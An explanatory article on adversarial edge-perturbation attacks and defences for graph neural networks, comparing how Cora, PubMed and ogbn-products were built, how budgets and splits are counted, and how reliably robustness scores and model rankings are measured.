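# Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products as tests of robustness in graph learning

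## Node classification and attacks on graphs

Cora, PubMed and ogbn-products are public datasets for node classification, the machine-learning task of predicting a category for each node of a graph. In Cora and PubMed, the nodes are scientific papers linked by citations, and the category is a paper's topic. In ogbn-products, the nodes are Amazon products, linked when customers buy them together, and the category is a product's type. The most successful models for this task use the links between nodes as well as the nodes' own contents, so someone who can alter the links may be able to alter the predictions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first published study of such attacks on neural networks for graphs with node features. It noted that spammers and fraudsters already plant false data in social networks and on shopping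 sites. Researchers have since proposed many attacks and defences, and they often compare them on these datasets.

### Graphs and the models that classify their nodes

A graph consists of $n$ nodes and a set $E$ of edges, each joining two nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. In a citation graph such as Cora, each citation has a direction, but most work in this area ignores it, so $A$ is symmetric. The degree $d_i$ of node $i$ is the number of edges it has. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node; for a paper in Cora, the row records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Each node $i$ also has a label $y_i$, its correct category.

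In node classification a model receives the labels of some nodes and has to predict the others. The usual starting point is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. It is the simplest widely used example of a graph neural network (GNN), a model that builds up a representation of each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. One layer of a GCN computes

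$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, which holds the node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives every node an extra edge to itself, so that its own representation is combined with its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the degrees counted with this extra edge, $\tilde{D}_{ii} = d_i + 1$. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ is learned in training and shared by all nodes. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and usually replaces negative numbers with zero, but the last layer instead uses the softmax, which turns each row into a probability for each class.

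For a single node $i$, the new representation is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, in which neighbour $j$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, followed by $W$ and $\sigma$. (People call this an average, although the weights need not add up to one.) The weights depend only on degrees, so training cannot reduce the weight of a suspicious neighbour, and an edge that an attacker inserted counts in the same way as a genuine one. Information travels one step per layer, so in the standard two-layer GCN a prediction depends on the node's neighbours and on their neighbours. An attacker can therefore sometimes change the prediction for a node without touching that node's own edges or features.

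The natural comparison is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that takes only a node's own features as input. This is equivalent to replacing $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ in the formula with the identity matrix. Attacks on links cannot change the MLP's predictions, but it also cannot use any information the links carry. With 20 labelled nodes per class for training, Kipf and Welling's MLP classified 55.1% of test nodes correctly on Cora and 71.4% on PubMed, compared with 81.5% and 79.0% for the GCN.

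Links help here because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. The name for this tendency is homophily, and a common measure of it, which Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, also uses, is the fraction of edges whose two ends share a label:

$$h = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E} \mathbf{1}[y_u = y_v].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When $h$ is near 1, averaging over neighbours strengthens the signal they share. When $h$ is near 0, the graph is heterophilous, and averaging can make nodes of different classes harder to tell apart. Bahi gives the example of fraud detection, where fraudulent accounts attach themselves to honest ones for cover.

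Node classification can be transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the graph used for training already contains the test nodes, with their features and edges but without their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph after training. Cora and PubMed are traditionally used in the transductive setting, whereas a shop that adds new products every day faces an inductive problem.

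### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker starts from the true graph and looks for a slightly different one on which the model makes as many mistakes as possible. Writing $A'$ for the altered adjacency matrix, $f_\theta$ for the model with its trained parameters $\theta$, and $T$ for the set of nodes under attack, the problem is

$$\max_{A' \in \mathcal{B}_\Delta(A)} \; \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(A', X)_i \neq y_i\right],$$

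where $\mathcal{B}_\Delta(A)$ contains every graph that differs from the original by at most $\Delta$ inserted or deleted edges. The number $\Delta$ is the budget. The objective compares predictions on the altered graph with the labels of the original one, and so presumes that the alteration leaves the correct answers as they were.

Attackers can also change node features. Zügner and colleagues counted feature and edge changes against a single budget, but most later defences address only edge changes. Some attacks are also restricted in ways meant to make the changes hard to notice, such as keeping the overall degree distribution nearly the same.

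Authors state budgets as a fixed number of edges, a share of all edges, or a share of the target node's degree. *GJDNet* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports accuracy under attack at "perturbation rates" from 0 to 0.25. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) allowed changes to 5% of the edges when attacking all test nodes of a trained model together. When attacking a single node, they allowed as many changes as the node had edges. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) combined an overall budget with a separate cap for each node.

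A toy model shows how the budget needed to flip a prediction grows with a node's degree. Suppose every node carries the number +1 or −1, which is also its correct label, and the classifier takes the sign of the mean over a node and its neighbours. If a +1 node has degree $d$ and its neighbours all carry +1, the sum over the node and its neighbours is $d + 1$. Each edge an attacker inserts to a −1 node lowers the sum by one, so after $k$ insertions it is $d + 1 - k$, and the prediction flips only when $k$ exceeds $d + 1$. A node of degree 2 therefore needs 4 insertions, and a node of degree 20 needs 22. Deleting an edge to a +1 neighbour also lowers the sum by one, so mixing deletions with insertions does not reduce the number of changes needed. Deletions alone can never flip the node, because its own +1 remains.

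High degree protects a node only when its neighbours largely agree. If 12 of the 20 neighbours carry +1 and 8 carry −1, the sum is $1 + 12 - 8 = 5$, and 6 insertions are enough to make it negative.

The best attack on a single node is easy to find in the toy model but not in a real GCN. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so an attacker could connect or disconnect about 3.7 million pairs, and there are roughly $10^{59}$ ways to choose ten changes, far too many to try. Nettack, developed by Zügner and colleagues, uses a greedy search. It scores each permitted change by its effect on the target, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. Many other methods treat edges as if they could be partly present, with values between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes hurt the model most.

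Gradient methods also cannot directly maximize the number of errors, because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They need a smooth substitute, and the choice matters a good deal. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked a GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges and found that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, directed much of the budget at nodes the model already misclassified. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) does not use gradients. It keeps a population of candidate alterations, recombines and mutates the best, and selects directly for low accuracy.

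### When, where and with what knowledge

The objective above holds $\theta$ fixed: the model has finished training on the clean graph, and the attacker alters the graph afterwards. This is evasion. In a poisoning attack the alteration comes before training, so the parameters themselves depend on it, and the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{A' \in \mathcal{B}_\Delta(A)} \; \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta^*}(A', X)_i \neq y_i\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A', X)\right).$$

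$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss that training minimises on the labelled nodes. Every candidate graph would, strictly, require training a new model. One shortcut is to find an alteration that works as evasion and hope it still does damage after retraining. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, instead computed gradients through the training run itself, treating the graph as one more setting to tune, only for the worse. (The toy classifier has nothing to learn, so for it evasion and poisoning coincide.)

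Poisoning fits the transductive setting, where the training graph already includes the test nodes and the model has to train on whatever graph the attacker left behind. Evasion fits the inductive setting. Gosch and colleagues proved that if evasion is combined with transductive learning, a defender who has the complete clean graph at training time can achieve perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy by storing that graph and using it in place of the altered one at test time. Such a defence would be useless for new nodes, which a transductive evasion test does not include.

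Attacks also differ in their targets. A local attack aims at one node, so $T$ has a single member. Nettack is the standard example, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) lists it among the first methods in the field. A global attack, such as the meta-gradient method of Zügner and Günnemann, tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes with one shared budget. It can need fewer edges per node, because each added edge can affect two targets. Suppose an attacker picks four +1 nodes and four −1 nodes in the toy model, all of degree 2 and all in agreement with their neighbours. Joining each of the +1 nodes to each of the −1 nodes takes 16 edges and flips all eight nodes, which is two edges per node, compared with four for a single target. A global attacker must also decide which nodes to leave alone, since any budget used on a node that doesn't flip is wasted.

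The remaining question is what the attacker knows. With full knowledge, which the literature calls a white-box attack, the attacker has the graph, the labels, the model and its trained parameters. With partial knowledge some of this is missing. In the setting of Zügner and Günnemann the attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels but knows nothing about the model, and so trains a surrogate, a stand-in model to attack in its place. The surrogate in Nettack is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers,

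$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2},$$

which is simple enough that the effect of adding or removing one edge is cheap to compute. The attacker then hands over the altered graph and relies on the damage carrying across to the real model. Zügner and colleagues found that it often does. It may not if the two models differ a lot in design, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) cautions.

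Geisler and colleagues assess defences with white-box attacks because these come closest to the worst case, although real attackers rarely have the full knowledge such attacks assume. The aim is to measure how far accuracy can fall, and an attack based on incomplete knowledge can understate the drop. For the same reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues argue for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence under test.

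### Scoring the result

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Some papers instead report the misclassification rate, which is one minus the adversarial accuracy, so a model with an adversarial accuracy of 60% has a misclassification rate of 40%.

A robustness score depends on the attack and budget as well as the model. No practical method is sure to find the worst graph within the budget, so the adversarial accuracy reported in a paper is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, which may be much lower. The search method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues caused about 11% more loss of accuracy on average than the best earlier attack, so models that had looked moderately robust under the earlier attack were weaker than their scores suggested.

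The accuracy of an MLP, which ignores the links, is a useful baseline for these scores. If an attack pushes a GNN's accuracy below it, a user who expected the attack would have done better to discard the links. Zügner and Günnemann showed that small alterations can push a GCN below a baseline that ignores the links. By the figures of Kipf and Welling, an attack would have to lower the GCN's accuracy by 26.4 percentage points on Cora to match the MLP's, but by only 7.6 on PubMed.

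## How the three datasets were built and what accuracy on them measures

Researchers built Cora and PubMed to study how citations can help a program classify papers, and ogbn-products to train graph neural networks on millions of nodes. People who study attacks later adopted the three datasets as tests of robustness, along with the earlier decisions about which links to count and which words to keep.

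### Where the papers and products came from

Cora is named after an internet portal that Andrew McCallum and colleagues had built by 2000. The portal arranged computer science papers under a hierarchy of topics and recorded which paper cited which. In 2003 Qing Lu and Lise Getoor extracted 2,708 machine-learning papers from this collection. According to the dataset history in *Graph Learning Indexer* (2022), a paper about a platform for sharing graph datasets, they were the first to set the task of predicting a paper's category from its words and citations. Each paper has one of seven labels, all subfields of machine learning. The classes are uneven in size, with 818 papers on neural networks and only 180 on rule learning.

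*Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zou, Jia and colleagues, 2019) used the early files to trace how Lu and Getoor made the features. Lu and Getoor reduced words to their stems and kept the 1,433 stems that occurred at least ten times in the collection. Each paper therefore has 1,433 features, each either zero or one. Later versions changed little. Most authors use the version that Zhilin Yang, William Cohen and Ruslan Salakhutdinov released in 2016 with their Planetoid method.

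Galileo Namata and colleagues built the PubMed dataset in 2012 from the large public database of biomedical papers of the same name. It contains 19,717 papers on diabetes in three classes: type 1, type 2, and diabetes that experimenters induced, usually in animals. Edges are again citations. The features are TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights for 500 words, so a word counts for more if the paper uses it often and for less if many other papers use it too. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), a study of attacks, wrongly describes these features as binary. The mistake could matter to someone who attacks features, because switching a word on or off is a well-defined change in Cora but has no direct equivalent in PubMed. Authors also commonly credit the dataset to a 2008 paper by Prithviraj Sen and colleagues, which, as *Graph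 Learning Indexer* points out, does not contain it.

ogbn-products began as a network of Amazon products that Kush Bhatia and colleagues published in a 2016 repository of classification datasets. Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues turned it into a node classification task in 2019. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) then adopted the graph, labels and features but replaced the split between training and test nodes. The edges are unweighted, so the graph does not record how many customers bought two products together. Each product's label is its top-level category, one of 47.

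The product features start as a bag of words, a count of the words in the product's description that ignores their order. The benchmark's website, Open Graph Benchmark's *Node Property Prediction*, explains that principal component analysis then reduces these counts to 100 numbers. This technique replaces many variables with a few weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. No single feature of a product therefore corresponds to a word. (Some later researchers went back to the original text of all three datasets.)

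In the table below, the edge counts for Cora and PubMed come from Zou and colleagues, and the ogbn-products row comes from Hu and colleagues. The mean degree is $2|E|/n$, since every edge adds one to the degree of two nodes. Homophily is $h$, as defined above.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Mean degree | Homophily | Standard split (training / validation / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
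| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 1,433 | 3.9 | 0.81 | 140 / 500 / 1,000 nodes |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 | 0.80 | 60 / 500 / 1,000 nodes |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 61,859,140 | 47 | 100 | 50.5 | 0.81 | 8% / 2% / 90%, by sales rank |

The three homophily values are almost the same, but PubMed's is somewhat less informative. Two papers picked at random share a label about 18% of the time in Cora and at least 33% of the time in PubMed, because PubMed has only three classes. More of the agreement between neighbours in PubMed could therefore arise by chance. PubMed also has lower node homophily than Cora, as *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning* (2023) notes. This alternative measure averages the share of each node's neighbours that have its label, so papers with few citations count as much as papers with many.

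Two other datasets often appear alongside these three. CiteSeer is a citation graph of about 3,300 computer science papers in six classes, similar to Cora in origin and construction. The larger ogbn-arxiv has 169,343 computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv, in 40 subject areas. Hu and colleagues built it for the same benchmark as ogbn-products.

### Several graphs called Cora

Researchers report that "Cora" has 5,069, 5,278, 5,429 or 10,556 edges. Most of the differences come from how they count edges.

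*Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* uses the figure of 5,429, which is the number of citations. Two papers that cite each other add two citations to that count but only one edge to an undirected graph. Zou and colleagues checked the adjacency matrix, removed self-loops (edges from a paper to itself) and counted 5,278 edges. They remark that various papers have the number wrong, including the one that introduced the GCN. The figure of 10,556 is twice 5,278. Common software, such as PyTorch Geometric, stores each undirected edge once in each direction, and some authors report the number of stored entries.

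The smallest edge count for Cora, 5,069, covers only its largest connected component, the biggest set of papers in which every paper can reach every other along edges. This component has 2,485 papers, and the remaining 223 form small fragments with 209 edges in total. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, kept only the largest component of each dataset, and many studies of attacks do the same. PubMed is connected, so this step does not change it, and its two usual edge counts, 44,338 and 44,324, are nearly equal.

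These conventions affect the attacker's budget when it is a share of the edges. A budget of 5% allows 253 changes if the count is 5,069 and 271 if it is 5,429. Taking 5% of the doubled list would allow 527, about twice as many, and a defence would look weaker only because the list counts each edge twice.

Cora ML is a different graph from Cora, though it comes from the same collection of papers. Its largest component has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar. For example, Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora ML, but *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* lists the Cora with 2,708 papers among the datasets of the Nettack study. Cora Full is a much larger extract with many more classes, on which the GCN of Shchur and colleagues reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 81.5% on Cora. Comparing two attacks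 on "Cora" therefore first requires checking that the numbers of nodes and edges match.

### Duplicates and label words

Zou and colleagues also looked for errors in Cora and found that 32 of its 2,708 entries are copies of 13 papers. They could not trace another nine entries. For 1,145 papers (42.3%), the title or abstract includes the words of the paper's own label. These words are among the features, which they call an information leak.

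Label words in a paper's text leak its class only for some classes. Of the 217 papers on reinforcement learning, 134 contain the words "reinforcement learning", and only 22 papers in other classes do, so the phrase strongly indicates the class. In the class "theory", 84 of 351 papers contain the label word, but so do 224 papers from other classes, so a classifier that relied on it would usually be wrong. In any case, a person sorting papers by topic would also read the abstract, and it's not obvious that a program should have to do without it.

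To remove both problems, Zou and colleagues made a cleaned version, CoraR, with 2,680 papers. They merged the copies, dropped the untraceable papers and replaced the word indicators with the average of the title's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. When they trained on all labels outside the validation and test sets, the GCN's accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.4% on Cora to 85.9% on CoraR. Other models lost more. ASGCN, a variant that samples neighbours instead of using all of them, was more accurate than the GCN on Cora but less accurate on CoraR, falling from 87.2% to 84.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the duplicates, because the features also changed.

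CiteSeer is in worse condition. Among the papers whose text they could recover, Zou and colleagues found 161 entries that represented only 80 papers, and some copies of the same paper had different labels. If a paper can have only one category, at least one label in each such pair must be wrong. They did not check PubMed this way, and their study predates ogbn-products, so its figures are not evidence of how many duplicates or wrong labels those two datasets contain.

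### Which labels the model sees

A split assigns nodes to three groups. The model learns from the labels of the training nodes, its developers use the validation nodes to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the reported accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly. The Planetoid split, which Yang and colleagues released for Cora and PubMed, has 20 training nodes per class, 500 validation nodes and 1,000 test nodes. That makes 140 training labels on Cora and 60 on PubMed, about 0.3% of its papers. The setting is transductive, meaning that the other papers stay in the graph during training, without their labels.

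Other authors train on every node outside the validation and test sets, which gives them 1,208 labels on Cora and 18,217 on PubMed. The extra labels make a large difference, so a PubMed score is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used. Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 79.0% of PubMed's test papers correctly with 60 labels, and Zou and colleagues obtained 88.0% from a GCN with 18,217.

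Hu and colleagues split ogbn-products by sales rank, using the best-selling 8% (about 196,000 products) for training, the next 2% for validation, and the remaining 90% for testing. They reason that a company would pay people to label its most important products first and leave the rest to a model. Chiang and colleagues had instead picked 90% of the products at random for training, so their test products closely resembled their training products.

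To measure how much harder the sales-rank split is, Hu and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, a GNN that handles a node's own features separately from the average over its neighbours, on either a random 8% of the products or the best-selling 8%. With the random 8%, it classified 88.2% of the test products correctly, about one percentage point less than in training. With the best-selling 8%, it classified 94.1% of the training products correctly, 92.2% of the validation products and 78.5% of the test products. Most of the drop therefore comes from moving to less popular products. Since the validation products are also best-sellers, a developer who tunes a model on them will see little of this drop before testing.

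The Planetoid split and ogbn-products also differ in how precisely they measure accuracy. If a model is right about 80% of the time, a test on 1,000 randomly drawn nodes has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. For the 2.2 million test products in ogbn-products, the same calculation gives about 0.03 points. A half-point difference between models is therefore hard to interpret on the Planetoid split. On ogbn-products, the main uncertainty comes from sources other than the size of the test set.

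### What words and links each contribute

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly before any attack. By itself, it doesn't show whether the model relies on the nodes' features or on their links, which matters for an attack on links. One way to find out is to compare a GNN with a model that uses only the features or only the links.

Shchur and colleagues compared an MLP, a GCN and label propagation, which ignores features and spreads the known labels along the edges until every node has one. They used 20 training labels per class and averaged the results over 100 random splits. On Cora, the MLP scored 58.2%, label propagation 74.4% and the GCN 81.5%, so a paper's citations are a better guide to its topic than its words, at least when labels are few. On PubMed, the MLP scored 70.0%, label propagation 70.5% and the GCN 77.8%, so links and words were about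 equally useful. An attacker who could make all the links useless would do far more damage on Cora than on PubMed.

On ogbn-products, Hu and colleagues obtained 61.1% accuracy with an MLP, 75.6% with a GCN and 79.1% with the best GNN they tried. The GCN's 14.6-point lead over the MLP falls between its leads on Cora and PubMed, and is similar to its lead on ogbn-arxiv, where the MLP scored 55.5% and the GCN 71.7%.

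All of this assumes that the MLP is as good as it could be. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (Katsman, Lou and Gilbert, 2024) argues that researchers have routinely neglected to tune it. Their carefully tuned MLP reached 69.4% on Cora and 86.8% on PubMed. The PubMed score is higher than most of the GNN scores they list, including 78.8% for the GCN, and they conclude that an MLP almost solves PubMed. They still recommend Cora as a benchmark because a substantial gap remains there.

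The PubMed comparison is probably between models trained on different numbers of labels. Katsman and colleagues copied the GNN scores from earlier papers, and their own MLP scored 86.8%, far above anything others have obtained from an MLP with 60 labels. Kipf and Welling's MLP reached 71.4%, and the one in *Graph Learning Indexer* reached 73.7%. Tuning could explain part of the difference, but a much larger set of training labels is a more likely explanation. If so, the new MLP should be compared with the GCN of Zou and colleagues, which scored 88.0% with 18,217 labels.

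When labels are plentiful, PubMed's links add very little accuracy. A GCN, which uses the links, reaches 88.0%, only about one point more than the 86.8% of an MLP, which ignores them. An attack that lowered the GCN's accuracy by two points would therefore put it below the MLP, whereas with 60 labels it would take a drop of 7.6 points.

The gap between the GCN and the MLP is better established on Cora. Katsman and colleagues tuned both models themselves and varied the number of word features. The MLP improved with more words, but the GCN stayed 15 to 20 points ahead even with more than 600. In the same experiment on Amazon Computers, another product graph, the gap narrowed from over 30 points to less than 6. Katsman and colleagues suggest that the features of such datasets already contain much of the information in the graph.

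Node features can also encode the graph's links by design. OpenCodePapers' *node property prediction on ogbn products*, a list of published scores, includes an MLP with 80.5% accuracy, higher than every GNN that Hu and colleagues tried. Its features come from a language model trained to predict a product's neighbours from its description. Such an MLP takes no links as input, but an attacker who altered the graph before the language model was trained could still affect the MLP's predictions. It would therefore be a poor choice for a baseline that is meant to be unaffected by changes to the links.

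### How stable the rankings are

Shchur and colleagues tested whether the published differences between GNNs were real. They trained the GCN and three newer designs with the same procedure and the same search for good settings. The newer designs were the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; MoNet, which learns weights that depend on the nodes' positions in the graph; and GraphSAGE, in three versions.

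The models' ranking changed between the Planetoid split and a single random split of the same size. On Cora, GAT scored 82.8%, MoNet 82.2% and GCN 81.9% on the Planetoid split, but on the random split GCN scored 79.0% and the other two 77.9%. On PubMed, GCN led on the Planetoid split with 79.0%, but on the random split it scored 69.5% and tied with GAT for last place, behind MoNet and a version of GraphSAGE.

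The GCN's accuracy on PubMed fell by 9.5 points when only the choice of labelled and test papers changed, which is more than the 7.6 points by which Kipf and Welling's GCN beat their MLP. With 60 training labels, a few untypical papers can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Over 100 splits, the standard deviation of the GCN's accuracy was 2.9 points on PubMed, compared with 1.3 on Cora. If one defence beats another by two points on a single split of PubMed, the choice of split may explain the lead.

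Averaging accuracy over 100 splits removed most of the differences between designs. GCN, GAT and MoNet all scored between 81.3% and 81.8% on Cora, and the plain GCN had the best average rank across eight datasets. Shchur and colleagues recommend always using several splits, and cite Zügner and colleagues' work on attacks as a further reason.

Eight years later, Ritzert (2026) gathered a much larger body of results in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, using language models to find result tables in papers and copy the numbers into a database. By 15 October 2026 it held 27,723 results on 111 datasets, from 885 peer-reviewed papers found by following citations. When he checked the system against ten papers he had annotated by hand, 99.2% of the results it extracted were correct, but it had found only 63.9% of those it should have. He left out experiments with attacks, so his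 figures describe ordinary graph learning and apply to research on robustness only by analogy.

For each dataset, Ritzert compared the best non-MLP result in each paper with the best MLP result published at any time. On PubMed and some other datasets, many papers contain no method that beats this MLP. This is consistent with PubMed's links adding little when labels are plentiful, but the comparison may exaggerate the problem. A GNN with 60 labels usually scores about 80%, so it would score below an MLP with 86.8% even if the MLP had hundreds of times as many labels. Ritzert's system rejects results whose split openly conflicts with the standard one, but he acknowledges that it may still merge results from incompatible experiments.

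Ritzert's other main finding is that many papers understate the results of their baselines, the older methods they compare with their own. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline result was significantly worse than one already published for the same method. Papers with longer tables are more likely to fall into this group, and Ritzert did not correct for that. Of the individual results, 16.8% were understated in this way, or 24.8% if better results that appeared later are included. The rates were lower on the Open Graph Benchmark datasets, which have a public leaderboard where authors can look up the best known scores.

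To see whether the understatement was large enough to matter, Ritzert calculated how far the better figure would move each understated method towards the best result on the dataset. In 38.5% of cases it closed at least half of the distance. On citation datasets the share was 26.2%, the lowest of any group he examined. (He also found that 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers in one comparison still used old heterophilous graphs such as Texas and Squirrel, a group to which Cora does not belong.)

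## Graph size, node degree and the attacker's budget

Many attacks used on Cora cannot run on ogbn-products because their memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, so researchers test the large graph against fewer attacks than the small ones. Nodes in ogbn-products also have about 13 times as many neighbours on average as those in Cora, so the same percentage budget lets an attacker change many more edges per node.

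### Why most attacks stop at PubMed

A gradient attack estimates how the model's loss would change if the attacker added or removed an edge between two nodes. The simplest implementation stores a number for every pair of nodes, which takes a matrix of $n^2$ entries for a graph of $n$ nodes. Geisler and colleagues calculated that, at four bytes per entry, this matrix takes up 36 MB for Cora ML, 1.56 GB for PubMed, 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv and 24 TB for ogbn-products. Storing only the existing edges of ogbn-products takes 2.47 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

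The attack needs several times more memory than the matrix because it also stores intermediate results. It takes about 20 GB on PubMed and would take about 1 TB on ogbn-arxiv. This is why researchers often treated PubMed, with fewer than 20,000 nodes, as a large graph.

Geisler and colleagues avoided the full matrix by looking at only a small random part of it at a time. Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works as follows:

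1. Draw a block of $b$ node pairs at random, and give each pair a weight close to zero. The weight is the probability that the attack will flip the pair, which means adding the edge if it is absent or deleting it if it is present.
2. Run the model on the graph with these partial changes, and use the gradient to raise the weights of the pairs that do the most damage.
3. Scale the weights back so that they add up to no more than the budget $\Delta$.
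4. Keep the pairs that still have weight, replace the others with new random pairs, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs, tune the remaining weights, and pick the final changes according to their probabilities.

The extra memory is proportional to $b$ and does not depend on the number of nodes. On ogbn-arxiv the attack used about 4 GB.

PR-BCD searches only a tiny fraction of the node pairs in a very large graph. Cora ML has about 4 million pairs, so a block of one million covers a quarter of them. ogbn-products has about 3 trillion, so 400 rounds of drawing blocks of 10 million can cover at most 0.13% of them. Geisler and colleagues argue that an attack can be effective without testing every pair, and cite earlier randomized attacks as evidence. On small graphs, PR-BCD was about as strong as the version with the full matrix, but on larger graphs its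 strength depended more on the block size.

A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, and later work suggests that this happens on large graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran their evolutionary attack on ogbn-arxiv in two ways, either against all target nodes together or against one group of targets after another. With a 1% budget, the GCN kept 66.9% accuracy under the first search and 61.1% under the second. With a 10% budget, it kept 63.5% and 47.6%. Only the search differed between the two attacks, so it accounts for the gap at each budget. Splitting the targets also made PR-BCD much stronger on ogbn-arxiv, but it did not help the evolutionary attack on Cora ML.

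### Spending a shared budget

A global attacker also has to decide which nodes to spend the budget on. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy spends much of it on nodes that the model already gets wrong. This is because the cross-entropy of a node is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so a given drop in $p$ raises the loss most when $p$ is already small.

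Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 for one node and 0.55 for another. Lowering the first probability to 0.01 raises the loss by 2.3 but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the node was already misclassified. Lowering the second to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.2 but makes a correct prediction wrong. Maximizing the total loss therefore favors the first change. The problem is worst when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes, because the attack can then use its whole budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues often saw the loss rise during an attack on a large graph while accuracy did not change.

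The remedy is to count only nodes that are still classified correctly. This doubled the drop in accuracy in a greedy attack on PubMed, which makes one change after another. It hardly helped in a gradient attack, because a node stops contributing to the gradient once it is misclassified. The edges that caused the misclassification then lose weight each time the attack scales the weights back to the budget. After a few rounds the node is classified correctly again, and the attack has to start over.

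Geisler and colleagues therefore used a loss that flattens out on both sides of the decision boundary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\right).$$

Here $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before the softmax, and $y$ is the correct class. The loss is steepest where the two scores are equal, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose predicted class is close to flipping. The attack still gains from pushing a flipped node a little further, which stops the node from flipping back, but it gains almost nothing from nodes far over the boundary.

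### The attack on ogbn-products

Geisler and colleagues used this loss and PR-BCD to carry out the first global attack on a graph with millions of nodes, targeting a three-layer GCN on the full ogbn-products. Training the GCN alone took about 30 GB of memory on a 32 GB graphics card, so they made room for the attack by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. Changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of the MLP that Hu and colleagues had trained (61.1%).

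They also proposed a defence that runs at this scale. A GCN takes a weighted sum over a node's neighbours, so one extreme neighbour can move the result a long way. The Soft Median first finds the median of the neighbours' representations, separately for each of their $k$ dimensions. It then gives neighbour $v$, with representation $x_v$, a weight that shrinks with its distance from this median $\bar{x}$:

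$$w_v \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_v - \bar{x} \rVert}{T\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the defence discounts neighbours far from the median. When $T$ is very large, all neighbours count equally and the result is the ordinary mean. When $T$ is close to zero, only the neighbour nearest the median counts. For any finite $T$, an attacker must control half of the inputs to move the result arbitrarily far, and no method of averaging can do better. This guarantee is limited, because a much smaller shift can be enough to change a label.

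The Soft Median defence did well in experiments. On Cora ML, changing 10% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%. With the same budget, the accuracy of PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, fell only from 82.1% to 77.0% when it used the Soft Median. In ogbn-products, attacks on single nodes could change half as many edges as the target had. They succeeded about 90% of the time without the defence and 1% of the time with it.

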